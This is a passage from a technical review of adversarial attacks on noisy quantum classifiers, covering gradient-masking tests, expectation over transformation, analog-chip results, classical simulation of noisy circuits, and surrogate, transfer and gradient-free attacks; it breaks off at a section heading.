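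Their first theorem requires a codebook that forms a 2-design, so its averages and variances match those of completely random transformations. Eve starts from U equal to the identity and computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to her circuit's parameters. Each derivative averages to zero over the codebook, and its variance is at most about 2/2ⁿ for ordinary rotation gates and a ±1 readout. With 10 qubits, a typical derivative is no larger than about 0.04. A second theorem shows that separate random encoders on small blocks of qubits also make the variance fall exponentially, with a number of gates proportional to n instead of n².

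Gong and colleagues simulated classifiers with 4 to 14 qubits that recognize phases of a quantum magnet. The variance of Eve's derivatives fell exponentially as the number of qubits grew, for both global encoders and encoders made of two-qubit blocks. The simulations did not measure how often an attack succeeded.

The theory also leaves less of a safety margin than Gong and colleagues suggest. They argue that the gradient vanishes as 1/2ⁿ, faster than the perturbation an attacker needs, which can shrink as 1/√(2ⁿ). For ordinary rotation gates, however, the gradient's variance falls as 1/2ⁿ, so its typical size falls only as 1/√(2ⁿ), the same rate as the perturbation.

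The protection a secret encoder gives depends on how often Alice changes it. If she draws a new one for every shot, Eve cannot recover a useful gradient by averaging, because the average is zero. Eve's operation then acts like global depolarizing noise, which does not change the most probable label if the classes are balanced. Changing the encoder this often is closer to encryption than to gradient masking. If Alice keeps one encoder for many shots and Eve can see Bob's results, Eve would need about 500 shots per derivative to reduce the statistical error to the size of a typical 10-qubit gradient. With 50 qubits, she would need more than 10¹⁴ shots per derivative.

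If Eve learns the encoder E, it no longer protects the classifier. She can reverse E, apply an ordinary adversarial perturbation and apply E again, and Bob's decoder then delivers exactly that perturbation to the classifier. Gong and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their other defense, which uses a secret error-correcting code against attacks on individual qubits. An attacker who knows the code faces a larger classifier, which is more vulnerable by their theorem.

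The scheme also protects only the path between Alice and Bob. An attacker who alters the image before Alice encodes it does not need to know E, because the decoder undoes the encoding and the classifier receives the altered image.

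## Tests for gradient masking, and what they exposed in classical defenses

Exact calculations can show whether a small quantum classifier is robust, but evaluators have to rely on attacks for larger ones. When an attack fails, they need to know whether the classifier is robust or the attack was too weak. Most of the tests they use for this come from 2018 work by Athalye and colleagues on classical image networks. The evidence on how well these tests work also comes from classical systems, of which a family of analog chips is the most similar to a noisy quantum processor.

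### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of useless gradients. The first section mentioned two of them, randomness at test time and very long computations. The other is a step function or numerical error that leaves the gradient missing or wrong, which they call a shattered gradient. (Rounding a heavily depolarized output to 32 bits has this effect.)

Each cause has a remedy. For shattered gradients, the attacker runs the real defense forward but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the derivative. For long computations, the attacker can do the same or rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the long loop. The remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defense applies a random transformation t to the input x before the classifier f, the attacker follows the gradient of the average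 output:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)), summed over k random draws tᵢ.

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker averages the gradients from k draws at every step and moves in that direction. The statistical error falls as 1/√k. On a quantum device, the shots behind each gradient estimate already do part of this averaging.

### Five warning signs

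An evaluator often doesn't know in advance whether a defense spoils the gradient. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest it does.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterated one | Extra steps should only help, so the iterated attack has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more |
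| An attack with no perturbation limit leaves some accuracy | Without a limit, the attacker could turn the input into an example of another class |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing |
| A larger limit does not raise the success rate | Every perturbation allowed before is still allowed |

The sign-only classifier from the first section shows the fourth warning sign of gradient masking. FGSM leaves the input unchanged at 0.70, but about one in 14 random points within the perturbation limit changes the label. In a 256-pixel image, random perturbations rarely align with the harmful direction, so the absence of this warning sign is weak evidence of robustness.

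Thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of 0s and 1s, showed the second sign. Combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the encoding then reduced accuracy to 30%. The comparison between white-box and black-box attacks isn't always conclusive. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, interpret high accuracy under white-box attacks together with fair accuracy under black-box attacks as a mixture of masking and real robustness.

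### Seven of nine defenses

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from the 2018 machine learning conference ICLR. The designers of these defenses had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's name for gradient masking that a defense causes by design. The team broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two defenses used forms of adversarial training, and their designers' claims held up.

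Several of the broken defenses were randomized. One randomly switched off neurons in every layer, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step cut its accuracy to 9% when each pixel could change by at most 0.015, and to 0% when the limit was 0.031. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed averaging over more of the random patterns as "computationally impossible." Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced the accuracy to 0.0%. Accuracy also fell to 0% for a third group of defenses, some of which randomly dropped pixels or rebuilt images from patches.

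Averaging also helps attackers who don't use gradients. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) combined EOT with the Square attack and tested the combination on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). The Square attack is a random search that changes square patches of an image and keeps the changes that raise the loss. The combined attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomized defense and 70% against two others.

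Athalye and colleagues also do not count computing time as robustness. If an attack on one defense takes ten seconds and an equally successful attack on another takes one, the first defense is no more robust. By this rule, the 15 hours of machine time that Li and colleagues calculated for one 784-pixel image would slow an attacker but would not make the classifier more robust. Robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains after the attacker has spent that time.

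### A defense that passed all five tests

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might be incomplete, but after 2018 many researchers treated the absence of those signs as proof that a defense was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reported a counterexample called parametric noise injection, a defense that adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns the noise strength during training. It showed none of the five signs. The team attacked it with ten PGD steps and five restarts, first using single noisy gradients and then averaged ones. The table gives robust accuracy for two networks with noise in the weights, at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

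| Network | Without noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% (25 samples) |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% (5 samples) |

Under ordinary PGD, noise seemed to add almost ten points to the first network's robust accuracy. With averaged gradients, the noisy network did worse than the one without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy variants that they tested. (Five restarts also give a random classifier five chances to make a mistake, which may account for some of the gap to the noise-free network. It can't explain the 16-point drop between the two attacks on the noisy one, since both had five restarts.)

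The five signs detect attacks that get stuck or go the wrong way. Here the noisy gradients were still useful, and ten PGD steps did more damage than one FGSM step, as expected. However, the gradients were worse than those the attacker could have obtained. Popovic and colleagues therefore recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but caution that it may still miss some cases.

A fixed number of EOT samples may also be too small. *DRIFT* (2025) attacked a random defense with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Raising the number from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 6 points at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and by about 19 points at limits from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 samples lowered it by more than 6 points, so the attack had not converged.

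This casts some doubt on evaluations that look careful. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that its random defense kept 76.1% accuracy under 100 PGD steps, that more steps made the attack stronger, and that the gradient-free Square attack was weaker than the gradient-based ones. These results are consistent with useful gradients, but parametric noise injection also passed such comparisons, and the PGD test averaged only five samples per step.

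Averaging removes random error but leaves any fixed bias. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this in a defense that distorts the scores deterministically, which misleads an attacker however often they repeat a query. Gates that over-rotate could have a similar effect on a quantum classifier. If an attack stops improving as the number of shots increases, a biased gradient may therefore be limiting it.

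### Does the randomness itself help?

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) removed the randomness from three defenses by reusing the same random numbers for every input. For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust under PGD once each prediction combined about five noisy copies of the input. A defense that refines noisy inputs with an energy-based model did nearly as well with fixed noise as with random noise.

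The third defense adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to denoise images. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three fixed patterns, it matched the accuracy it had with fresh noise. Most of the robustness therefore came from the denoising, which changes how the classifier labels inputs near the image.

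Nobody can fix the outcome of a quantum measurement in this way, but a simulation can replace the sampled output with its exact expectation value. If a simulated classifier loses its robustness when both the labels and the attacker's gradients are exact, that robustness came from shot noise.

### Analog chips that seemed to resist attacks

The closest classical parallel to a noisy quantum processor is an analog in-memory computing chip. It stores a network's weights as the conductances of memory cells in a grid called a crossbar. Inputs arrive as voltages, and the output currents give the products of the inputs and weights. Resistance in the wires distorts the results, and the memory cells add both fixed and fluctuating errors.

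*On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) simulated image networks on such crossbars. One attacker knew the network but crafted adversarial examples as if it ran on exact digital hardware. Another attacked with the hardware in the loop, running each forward pass through the crossbar. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the least ideal crossbar.

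| Attack | Digital network | Crossbar, hardware ignored | Crossbar, hardware in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.4% | 88.3% | – |
| White-box PGD, limit 1/255 | 19.6% | 55.0% | 28.8% |
| White-box PGD, limit 2/255 | 0.5% | 17.2% | 1.9% |
| Surrogate networks, limit 4/255 | 18.9% | 30.4% | 1.3% |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, the apparent gain of 35 points shrank to 9 when the attacker used the hardware. Attacks built with surrogate networks trained on the crossbar's outputs left the crossbar less accurate than the digital network. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) attributes the protection against attackers unaware of the hardware to gradient obfuscation.

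Roy and colleagues found that their crossbar kept 71% accuracy under the Square attack, compared with 9% for the digital network. The attacker had run the search on the digital network and only transferred the results to the crossbar, so the difference shows mainly that the two networks have different weak points. Roy and colleagues instead conclude that the hardware changes the classification itself, because the Square attack uses no gradients. In a smaller test, the attacker queried a matching crossbar 30 times per image at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the crossbar kept 66.6% accuracy, about the same as the digital network's 67.5%.

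An attack that uses a poor hardware model can be weaker than one that uses none. Adversarial examples crafted for the least ideal crossbar left a nearly ideal one with 43% accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255, while examples crafted without a hardware model left it with 18%. An attacker who simulates a quantum processor with an outdated noise model could similarly end up with a weaker attack.

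The best evidence of a robustness gain that survives testing comes from a real chip. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 network on a 64-core IBM chip with phase-change memory (*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). Clean accuracy was 84.3% on the chip and 86.6% on a simulated digital accelerator. The chip was the most robust platform under PGD, Square and OnePixel, a gradient-free attack that changes very few pixels. In this first test, however, they crafted the adversarial examples on a software model of the chip.

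They then ran PGD and OnePixel attacks with the chip in the loop, using 1,000 test images. For PGD, they estimated the weights actually stored on the chip from 2,000 multiplications per crossbar, recorded the inputs to every layer, and computed the gradient in software. These attacks were more effective than those generated from the software model, but the chip still resisted them better than the digital accelerator resisted the attacks generated against it.

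This remaining gain may be real, but the attacks leave room for doubt. Each gradient combined a noisy pass through the chip with idealized derivatives, and Lammie and colleagues describe no averaging over repeated passes. OnePixel uses no gradient, but it compares noisy scores, and the Square results above show that averaging can strengthen such searches considerably. An attacker of a quantum processor can use the parameter-shift rule to measure derivatives on the machine itself instead of relying on idealized ones.

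Noise during training is a separate matter because it produces a different network. Lammie and colleagues found that training with simulated hardware noise improved robustness even when the network then ran on exact digital hardware. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that similar training significantly improved robustness, even with limited knowledge of the hardware's flaws in advance.

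In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained three image networks on a graphics processor at reduced voltage, which caused small arithmetic errors, and ran the finished networks at normal voltage. With matched random seeds, these networks were more accurate under 100-step PGD than those trained at normal voltage, at every perturbation limit where either version had any accuracy left. Randomness at test time can't explain this, since the finished networks were deterministic. But PGD was the only attack, and a tiny arithmetic error can lead training to a different solution, as a new seed can. The effect therefore needs confirmation over many seeds and with gradient-free attacks.

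### A protocol for a noisy quantum classifier

These results suggest that evaluators testing a quantum classifier should first fix the norm, the perturbation limit and the number of shots used to produce each label. They also need a noise-free control with the same trained parameters and the same attack. Classifiers retrained at each noise level need a separate comparison.

The next step is to keep the defender's shots fixed and increase the attacker's until robust accuracy stops falling, since an attack can fail because it uses too few shots. For the one-qubit classifier at x = 0.70, with depolarizing noise of p = 0.9 and labels from exact probabilities, an FGSM attacker with one shot at each of the two shifted settings fails about 70% of the time. With the 280 shots calculated earlier, the attacker fails only about 5% of the time, although the boundary has not moved.

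The evaluator then varies the device noise. At each level, they craft one set of adversarial examples on the noisy classifier and another on the noise-free version, and test both sets on each. If the noise-free set fools the noisy classifier and the noisy set doesn't, the noise has spoiled only the gradient. If neither set fools the noisy classifier, even with many shots, the boundary may have moved away from these inputs. The evaluator can check the evaluation with global depolarizing noise, because with balanced classes and exact probabilities, the same examples should work at every level below p = 1.

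The remaining comparisons follow the original warning signs. The evaluator runs one-step, iterated and gradient-free attacks, each with its own shot sweep, then raises the perturbation limit until accuracy reaches zero. In the table, "real robustness" means noise makes the classifier harder to fool than the control.

| Test | Prediction if the gradient is masked | Prediction if the robustness is real |
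|---|---|---|
| More shots for the attacker | Robust accuracy falls toward the control's | It levels off above the control's |
| Noise-free examples on the noisy classifier | They fool it | They mostly fail, as do examples from the noisy machine |
| Iterated against one-step attacks | Iterated attacks may do no better | Iterated attacks do at least as well |
| Gradient-free against gradient attacks | Gradient-free attacks may win | Gradient attacks do at least as well |
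| Larger perturbation limit | Accuracy may stall above zero | Accuracy falls to zero, but at larger limits than the control's |

A defense can mask gradients without producing every result in the middle column. Parametric noise injection, for example, would have failed only the first test, with EOT samples in place of shots.

The last test can also give a false positive. According to Liu's formula for single-shot labels, a two-class classifier under depolarizing noise of p = 0.9 keeps 45% accuracy even under an attack that always fools the noise-free circuit. Accuracy can stay high because the classifier has stopped working. If amplitude damping before the readout reaches 50%, the one-qubit classifier never outputs label 1, so no attack can change the label of a class 0 input. Reporting clean accuracy for each class would reveal this failure.

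### Scoring a label that is itself random

A quantum classifier can give different labels to the same input, so one evaluation per adversarial example isn't enough. A test should estimate the probability of a wrong label at the defender's number of shots, for both the clean and the attacked input.

Researchers score repeated evaluations in different ways. For their strictest results, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The random-resizing defense's accuracy still fell to 0.0% under this rule. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who can resubmit the same input and needs only one mistake. If a single answer is correct with probability q, N independent answers are all correct with probability q^N.

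The choice of rule matters a great deal near the boundary. The table shows these rules applied to the noise-free one-qubit classifier, with each label decided by a majority vote over 100 shots.

| Scoring rule | Clean input, x = 0.70, counts as wrong | Attacked input, x = 0.80, counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 3% | 58% |
| At least one error in ten | 29% | Over 99% |
| Ten errors in ten | Almost never | 0.4% |
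| Exact probabilities | Never | Always |

The ten-out-of-ten rule makes this classifier look almost perfectly robust, even though its boundary lies within the attacker's limit. Under the at-least-one rule, a clean input counts as fooled 29% of the time. This is a weakness if attackers can resubmit inputs freely, but it is unrelated to adversarial perturbations. A classical defender can remove it by fixing the random seed. A quantum defender can use more shots or store the first label given to each input, though an attacker could bypass a stored label by changing a pixel very slightly.

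An evaluator can separate the attack's effect from ordinary sampling errors by subtracting the clean error probability from the attacked one. By this measure, the perturbation from 0.70 to 0.80 adds about 55 percentage points to the error probability of a single evaluation.

Lammie and colleagues instead discarded inputs that the chip misclassified before the attack and calculated the success rate on the rest. This works well for a deterministic classifier, but a random one can classify a clean input correctly by luck and then misclassify it on the next try. Suppose that, without noise, the single-shot classifier at p = 0.9 would give every input a definite label, 90% of them correct. With noise, it misclassifies on the second try about 46% of the inputs it got right on the first, so an attack that changes nothing would have a 46% success rate. Running this empty attack alongside the real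 one shows how much of the score is due to chance. In the chip experiment, these errors would have made the chip look less robust than it was, so they can't explain its remaining advantage.

An evaluator who runs several attacks on an image and keeps the one with the best measured score introduces another bias, because this partly selects for lucky measurements. Measuring the chosen attack again with fresh shots avoids this. More shots do not reduce the uncertainty from a small test set. With 100 images, the standard error can be about five percentage points.

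Drift can also look like an effect of the attack if the evaluator measures all the clean inputs first and the adversarial ones hours later. Lammie and colleagues alternated each adversarial input with its clean original, so the chip was in nearly the same state for both. The same schedule would suit a quantum processor whose errors change within a day.

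## Attacks adapted to a noisy quantum classifier

We learn little from a robustness test that uses weak attacks. An attacker who knows that the classifier is noisy can average out the noise, get the gradient from a classical simulation, train a copy of the classifier, or search for adversarial inputs without a gradient. These attacks require different knowledge, and each works better under some kinds of noise than others.

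### Averaging on the machine

Attackers of randomized classical defenses use EOT because each gradient they compute reflects only one random draw. A quantum expectation value is already an average, both over the measurement results and over the machine's random errors. *Enhancing classical simulation with noisy quantum devices* (2026) writes it as

⟨O⟩ = Tr(O · C̃(ρ)),

where ρ is the encoded input, O is the measured quantity and C̃ is the circuit with a noise channel attached to its gates. A noise channel is the average effect of all the errors that can occur, weighted by their probabilities. While these probabilities stay constant, the output is a fixed function of the input, with a fixed gradient.

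The attacker doesn't need to know which errors occurred. Suppose error pattern j occurs with probability pⱼ, independently in each shot, and changes the expectation value to fⱼ. The average of m shots then has mean f = Σ pⱼfⱼ and variance

(1 − f²)/m.

This is the formula for pure shot noise, with no extra term for the random errors. The quantum version of EOT therefore means taking more shots, in the numbers worked out earlier. In attacks with several steps, Li and colleagues found that using few shots in the early steps and more in the later ones can work better than dividing the same total evenly.

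Averaging also works despite most errors that move the decision boundary, because the attacker's measurements include the effects of those errors. With 10% amplitude damping, the one-qubit classifier changes its label at 0.841, and an attacker who tests inputs on the machine will find the boundary there. A gate that turns too far is an exception, because it also distorts the shifts in the parameter-shift rule and so biases the gradient estimate. The attacker can avoid this bias by comparing outputs at x + h and x − h for a small h, but for the one-qubit classifier with h = 0.1 this takes about 25 times as many shots. In six-qubit simulations without device noise, Li and colleagues found that these finite differences beat the parameter-shift rule only at very low shot counts, and only for a classifier that encodes the image twice.

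Drift limits what averaging can do. If the expectation value varies by a typical amount τ between calibrations, m shots from a single calibration period estimate its long-run average with an expected squared error of

(1 − f²)/m + τ².

More shots don't reduce the second term. With τ = 0.02, the two terms are about equal at 2,500 shots, so the attacker gains little by taking many more shots before the next calibration.

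To estimate a gradient, the attacker can run the two shifted circuits back to back, so that a slow change in the readout offset cancels in the difference. This matters when gradients are small. The shot counts from Li and colleagues imply that a typical gradient component of their 784-pixel classifier is about 0.002. If one output drifts by 0.01 between the two runs, the error in that component can reach 0.005.

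Even if an attacker averages out the noise perfectly, the decision boundary may move afterwards, so an adversarial example close to it may work on some days and not on others.

### Simulating the circuit

A white-box attacker who simulates the circuit classically gets exact gradients without taking any shots. The ten-qubit state of the 784-pixel classifier has 1,024 amplitudes, so one gradient takes a few hundred million arithmetic operations. That is less than a second on a laptop, compared with the 15 hours of machine time for the parameter-shift rule. Storing a full state takes about 17 gigabytes for 30 qubits and 18 million gigabytes for 50, so this method stops working somewhere between those sizes.

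The attacker also needs to know the gates and the trained parameters, which the owner may not be able to keep secret. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Quantum and Classical AI Security* mentions an attack on a quantum neural network running on trapped-ion hardware that combined adversarial examples with crosstalk and side-channel analysis. Side-channel analysis infers hidden information from physical traces such as timing.

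An ideal simulation can misplace the decision boundary, as in the earlier example with amplitude damping. In that case, the attacker can take the perturbation direction from the simulation and use the quantum hardware only to check the label.

Li and colleagues claim protection only for circuits that are too hard to simulate, and they argue that useful quantum classifiers will be that hard. But noise can make a circuit easier to simulate.

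### Noise that helps the simulator

Schuster, Yin and colleagues (2024) prove this for depolarizing noise in *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits*. Their method follows the measurement backward through the circuit as a sum of Pauli strings, as in the earlier section on decoherence. An n-qubit circuit can produce up to 4ⁿ strings, but noise shrinks those that involve many qubits much more than the others. The simulator therefore discards every string that involves more than a set number of qubits, which leaves few enough for a classical computer to track.

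If noise acts on every qubit in every layer, the computing time grows polynomially with the number of qubits, provided that the measured quantity is a sum of polynomially many Pauli strings. If it acts only on qubits that a gate is using, the time is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than any polynomial but faster than exponential. For L layers, a noise factor λ = e^(−γ) per qubit and a typical error η, the time in the second case is at most proportional to

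L · n^((1/γ) · ln(√(L+1)/η) − 1).

This guarantee is of little use for machines of today's size. With 50 layers, λ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the exponent is about 424, and the bound is better than brute-force simulation only above roughly 5,000 qubits. With λ = 0.9, the threshold is about 330 qubits. Actual simulations can do much better than the bound. Schuster and colleagues note that other groups soon classically simulated an experiment run on an IBM processor with many qubits and accurate gates.

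The theorem also covers only "most" inputs from a set whose average is close to the completely random state, and the average of encoded images is not. Suppose each pixel has its own qubit in the state cos x|0⟩ + sin x|1⟩, with x random between 0 and π/2. For 50 such pixels, the error bound is more than 200,000 times larger than for random 0s and 1s. An attacker can still discard the large strings and check on the machine whether the resulting adversarial example works.

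If the data enter only at the start of the circuit, the attacker needs to do the backward calculation only once. This calculation gives a formula for the output that holds for every image, and the attacker can get the gradients from it by automatic differentiation.

Other proofs cover different noise and different circuits:

- **Amplitude damping.** Martinez, Angrisani and Pankovets (2025), in *Efficient simulation of parametrized quantum circuits under non-unital noise through Pauli backpropagation*, extend the approach to damping, but assume random circuits. *Simulating quantum circuits with arbitrary local noise using Pauli Propagation* (2025) does so for most random circuits under any incoherent local noise. It leaves open the case of gates with correlated parameters, which are common in variational circuits.
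- **Commuting gates.** *Efficient simulation of noisy IQP circuits with amplitude-damping noise* (2026) needs no randomness. It covers circuits whose main gates all commute, a type that some quantum classifiers use, once their depth reaches the order of log n.
- **Few T gates.** Circuits made only of so-called Clifford gates are easy to simulate, and T gates are a common addition that makes them hard. *Pauli path simulations of noisy quantum circuits beyond average case* (2024) shows that, when T gates are rare, simulation becomes easy once errors occur more often than T gates.

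These results make device noise hard to rely on as a defense. The noise erases the contribution of large Pauli strings from both the gradient and the label, so a classifier that still works depends mainly on small strings, which a simulator can track. Schuster and colleagues also prove that if simulating a noise-free circuit takes exponential time, a noisy machine can reproduce its outputs on most inputs only if the noise per gate is at most on the order of log²(n)/n. For large n, a classifier this hard to simulate therefore needs a machine with very little noise, so its protection has to come from shot noise.

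There are exceptions. For a fixed input and low enough noise, a circuit can correct its own errors and remain hard to simulate. Some specially designed circuits can use amplitude damping to reproduce a noise-free computation. The theorems describe large n, so a machine with 100 qubits and 0.1% noise could have noticeably weaker gradients and still be too hard to simulate.

### When useful gradients make simulation possible

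A similar problem arises without any device noise. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, write a circuit's output as the overlap between the input state and the measurement traced backward through the gates. For n qubits, both lie in a space with 4ⁿ dimensions, and barren plateaus occur because two typical objects in that space have an exponentially small overlap. Known ways of avoiding barren plateaus confine the traced-back measurement to a much smaller part of the space, where a classical computer can often do the whole calculation.

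Some of these circuits require a quantum computer at the start, to measure properties of the input state or the gates, but all later calculations are classical. An attacker could make these measurements once and use them for many attacks, provided that a classical computer can work out the required properties of each new image.

Cerezo and colleagues examine the common architectures case by case and do not claim a general theorem. Many of their arguments concern averages over parameter settings, but an attacker faces one trained setting. They construct an artificial circuit that has no barren plateau and no known classical simulation, and note that even polynomial-time simulations can be too slow in practice.

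The strongest practical evidence comes from quantum convolutional networks, which combine neighboring qubits step by step until few are left. In *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks are Effectively Classically Simulable*, Bermejo, Braccia and colleagues (2024) trained a classical surrogate that matched or outperformed these networks on every benchmark dataset they tried, with up to 1,024 qubits. They suspect the benchmarks were too easy.

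Li and colleagues give the same architecture as an example whose gradients do not shrink exponentially. Its gradients would take fewer shots to measure than those of their own circuits, and an attacker may not have to measure them at all. A circuit with a barren plateau offers more protection, but its owner has trouble training it on a quantum computer. A classifier that its owner can train and an attacker can't simulate may exist, but nobody has yet demonstrated a large one under attack.

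### Learning a copy from the outputs

An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can learn a surrogate from the classifier's outputs. The one-qubit classifier's output always has the form A + B cos 2x + C sin 2x. With 1,000 shots at each of x = 0, π/3 and 2π/3, the attacker can estimate A, B and C and locate the boundary to within about 0.013. Later attacks on this classifier then need no further queries.

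Such a copy includes much of the device noise. Readout errors and damping before the readout change only A, B and C, so the attacker captures their effects by fitting those values. Over-rotation changes the frequency from 2 to 2.1, which a three-term formula would miss. After a recalibration, the attacker has to measure again.

Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, use the general form, which applies to every circuit that encodes data as rotation angles:

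f(x) = Σ (a_ω cos ωx + b_ω sin ωx), summed over the frequencies ω.

The number of frequencies can grow as L^d for d features and L encoding layers. Learning all of them is infeasible for an image, so the attacker needs an approximation with fewer terms.

Amplitude encoding has a simpler form. For an image written as a vector x of real pixel values, each expectation value is

f(x) = xᵀMx / ‖x‖²,

where M is a symmetric matrix. For 256 pixels, M contains 32,896 independent numbers. Noise after the encoding changes M but not the form of the equation. By a rough calculation for a typical deep circuit, about 80 million single-shot queries at random inputs would determine M to within a squared error of 10%. At 100 microseconds per shot, this takes a little over two hours, after which the attacker has a gradient for every image. Depolarizing noise would multiply the number of queries by about 1/(1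 − p)².

### Do attacks transfer between classical and quantum models?

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target if the attacker can train the surrogate on public data. Shot noise and device noise then don't affect how the attacker makes the adversarial example, but the attack works only if the surrogate shares the target's weaknesses.

West, Erfani and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, found that classical neural networks were poor surrogates for quantum classifiers. They simulated amplitude-encoded classifiers with 10 or 12 qubits and trained them on images of digits, clothing, faces, and ships and trucks. Adversarial images made with PGD for a convolutional network also fooled ResNet18, another classical network. A 200-layer quantum classifier largely resisted them, keeping reasonable accuracy even when each pixel could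 change by 0.2 or more. FGSM and AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, gave similar results. Adversarial images made for the quantum classifier, however, fooled both classical networks.

West and colleagues conclude that quantum classifiers learn different features from those that classical networks learn. Their attacks on the quantum classifier made recognizable changes, such as adding sleeves to a T-shirt, while attacks on classical networks produced patterns that looked like noise.

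Wendlinger and colleagues tested this on the images of plus signs, minus signs and T-shapes described in the first section. One of their surrogates was a classical Fourier network, which uses the sum of sines and cosines above but learns a limited set of frequencies. Adversarial images made with PGD to fool this network, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, lowered the accuracy of an angle-encoded quantum classifier by 50 percentage points. An amplitude-encoded classifier on the same data resisted transferred attacks.

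| Transfer | West and colleagues, amplitude encoding | Wendlinger and colleagues, amplitude encoding | Wendlinger and colleagues, angle encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical to quantum | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Works, especially from the Fourier network |
| Quantum to classical | Works | Mostly fails | Works, but less well on the Fourier network |

The two groups therefore agree that attacks designed against classical networks rarely fool amplitude-encoded classifiers. They disagree about whether attacks designed against amplitude-encoded classifiers fool classical networks, and about whether those attacks change the images in meaningful ways. In the second experiment, the changes were scattered across the whole image. The experiments used different datasets, circuit depths and training, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

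Attacks also transferred better after longer training. Images from the Fourier network fooled Wendlinger and colleagues' angle-encoded classifier more easily when it was trained for 100 passes through the data than for 20. The longer training also raised its Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the input, from 73 to 106. Penalizing large encoding weights lowered the bound to between 12 and 20 and made the classifier more resistant. This robustness comes from changes to the trained circuit, not from noise.

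*RobQuNNs* (2024) tested hybrid models, in which small quantum circuits process patches of an image before classical layers classify it. Adversarial images made with FGSM transferred well in both directions between these models and a classical network.

A quantum classifier that resists images made for a convolutional network may still be vulnerable to an attacker with a classical computer, who could train a similar quantum classifier in simulation and use it as the surrogate. West and colleagues simulated all their quantum classifiers on classical machines, and images made for the 200-layer classifier also fooled one with 500 layers, though less reliably than attacks transferred between classical networks. Both quantum classifiers have the quadratic form xᵀMx/‖x‖², which no classical surrogate in these experiments shared.

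The same weakness affects a detector proposed by West and colleagues. It raises an alarm when a classical and a quantum classifier disagree. With clothing images and ResNet18, it caught 795 of 1,000 attacked images and raised false alarms on 234 of 1,000 clean ones. An attacker who knows about the detector could start by attacking the quantum classifier, since the resulting images often fool both models, and look for one that both give the same wrong label.

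### Searching without a gradient

A gradient-free attack changes the image, compares the scores before and after, and keeps the change if it helped. The attacker needs only the scores. Because these come from the real machine, the search follows the machine's real decision boundary. The attack also avoids relying on gradients that are zero or misleading because of rounding.

However, shot noise is a serious problem for this search. Take a classifier with 784 inputs, a gradient of length 0.5 and a single ±1 output. A random change of Euclidean length 0.1 typically moves the score by only 0.0018. It takes about 1.7 million shots for each of the two scores, or 3.4 million in total, to tell with 95% confidence whether the score rose or fell. The parameter-shift rule would estimate the whole gradient to within about 45° of its true direction with about 2.5 million shots in total.

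Larger changes in the score take fewer shots to detect. A change of 0.1 takes only about 540 shots per score, so the Square attack, which changes whole patches at once, should be less affected by shot noise than a search with small random steps. Depolarizing noise again multiplies the number of shots needed by about 1/(1 − p)². Drift between two measurements can also look like an improvement, unless the attacker alternates between measuring the old and new images.

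There is little evidence on how well gradient-free attacks work against quantum classifiers. West and colleagues used one such method, the Square attack, but only as part of AutoAttack and in simulations without noise. Li and colleagues know of one earlier attack on a quantum classifier that estimated part of the gradient from random perturbations, but it was tested on a single problem without varying the number of shots. They leave gradient-free attacks under shot noise to future work.

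### Spreading the effort over many images or machines

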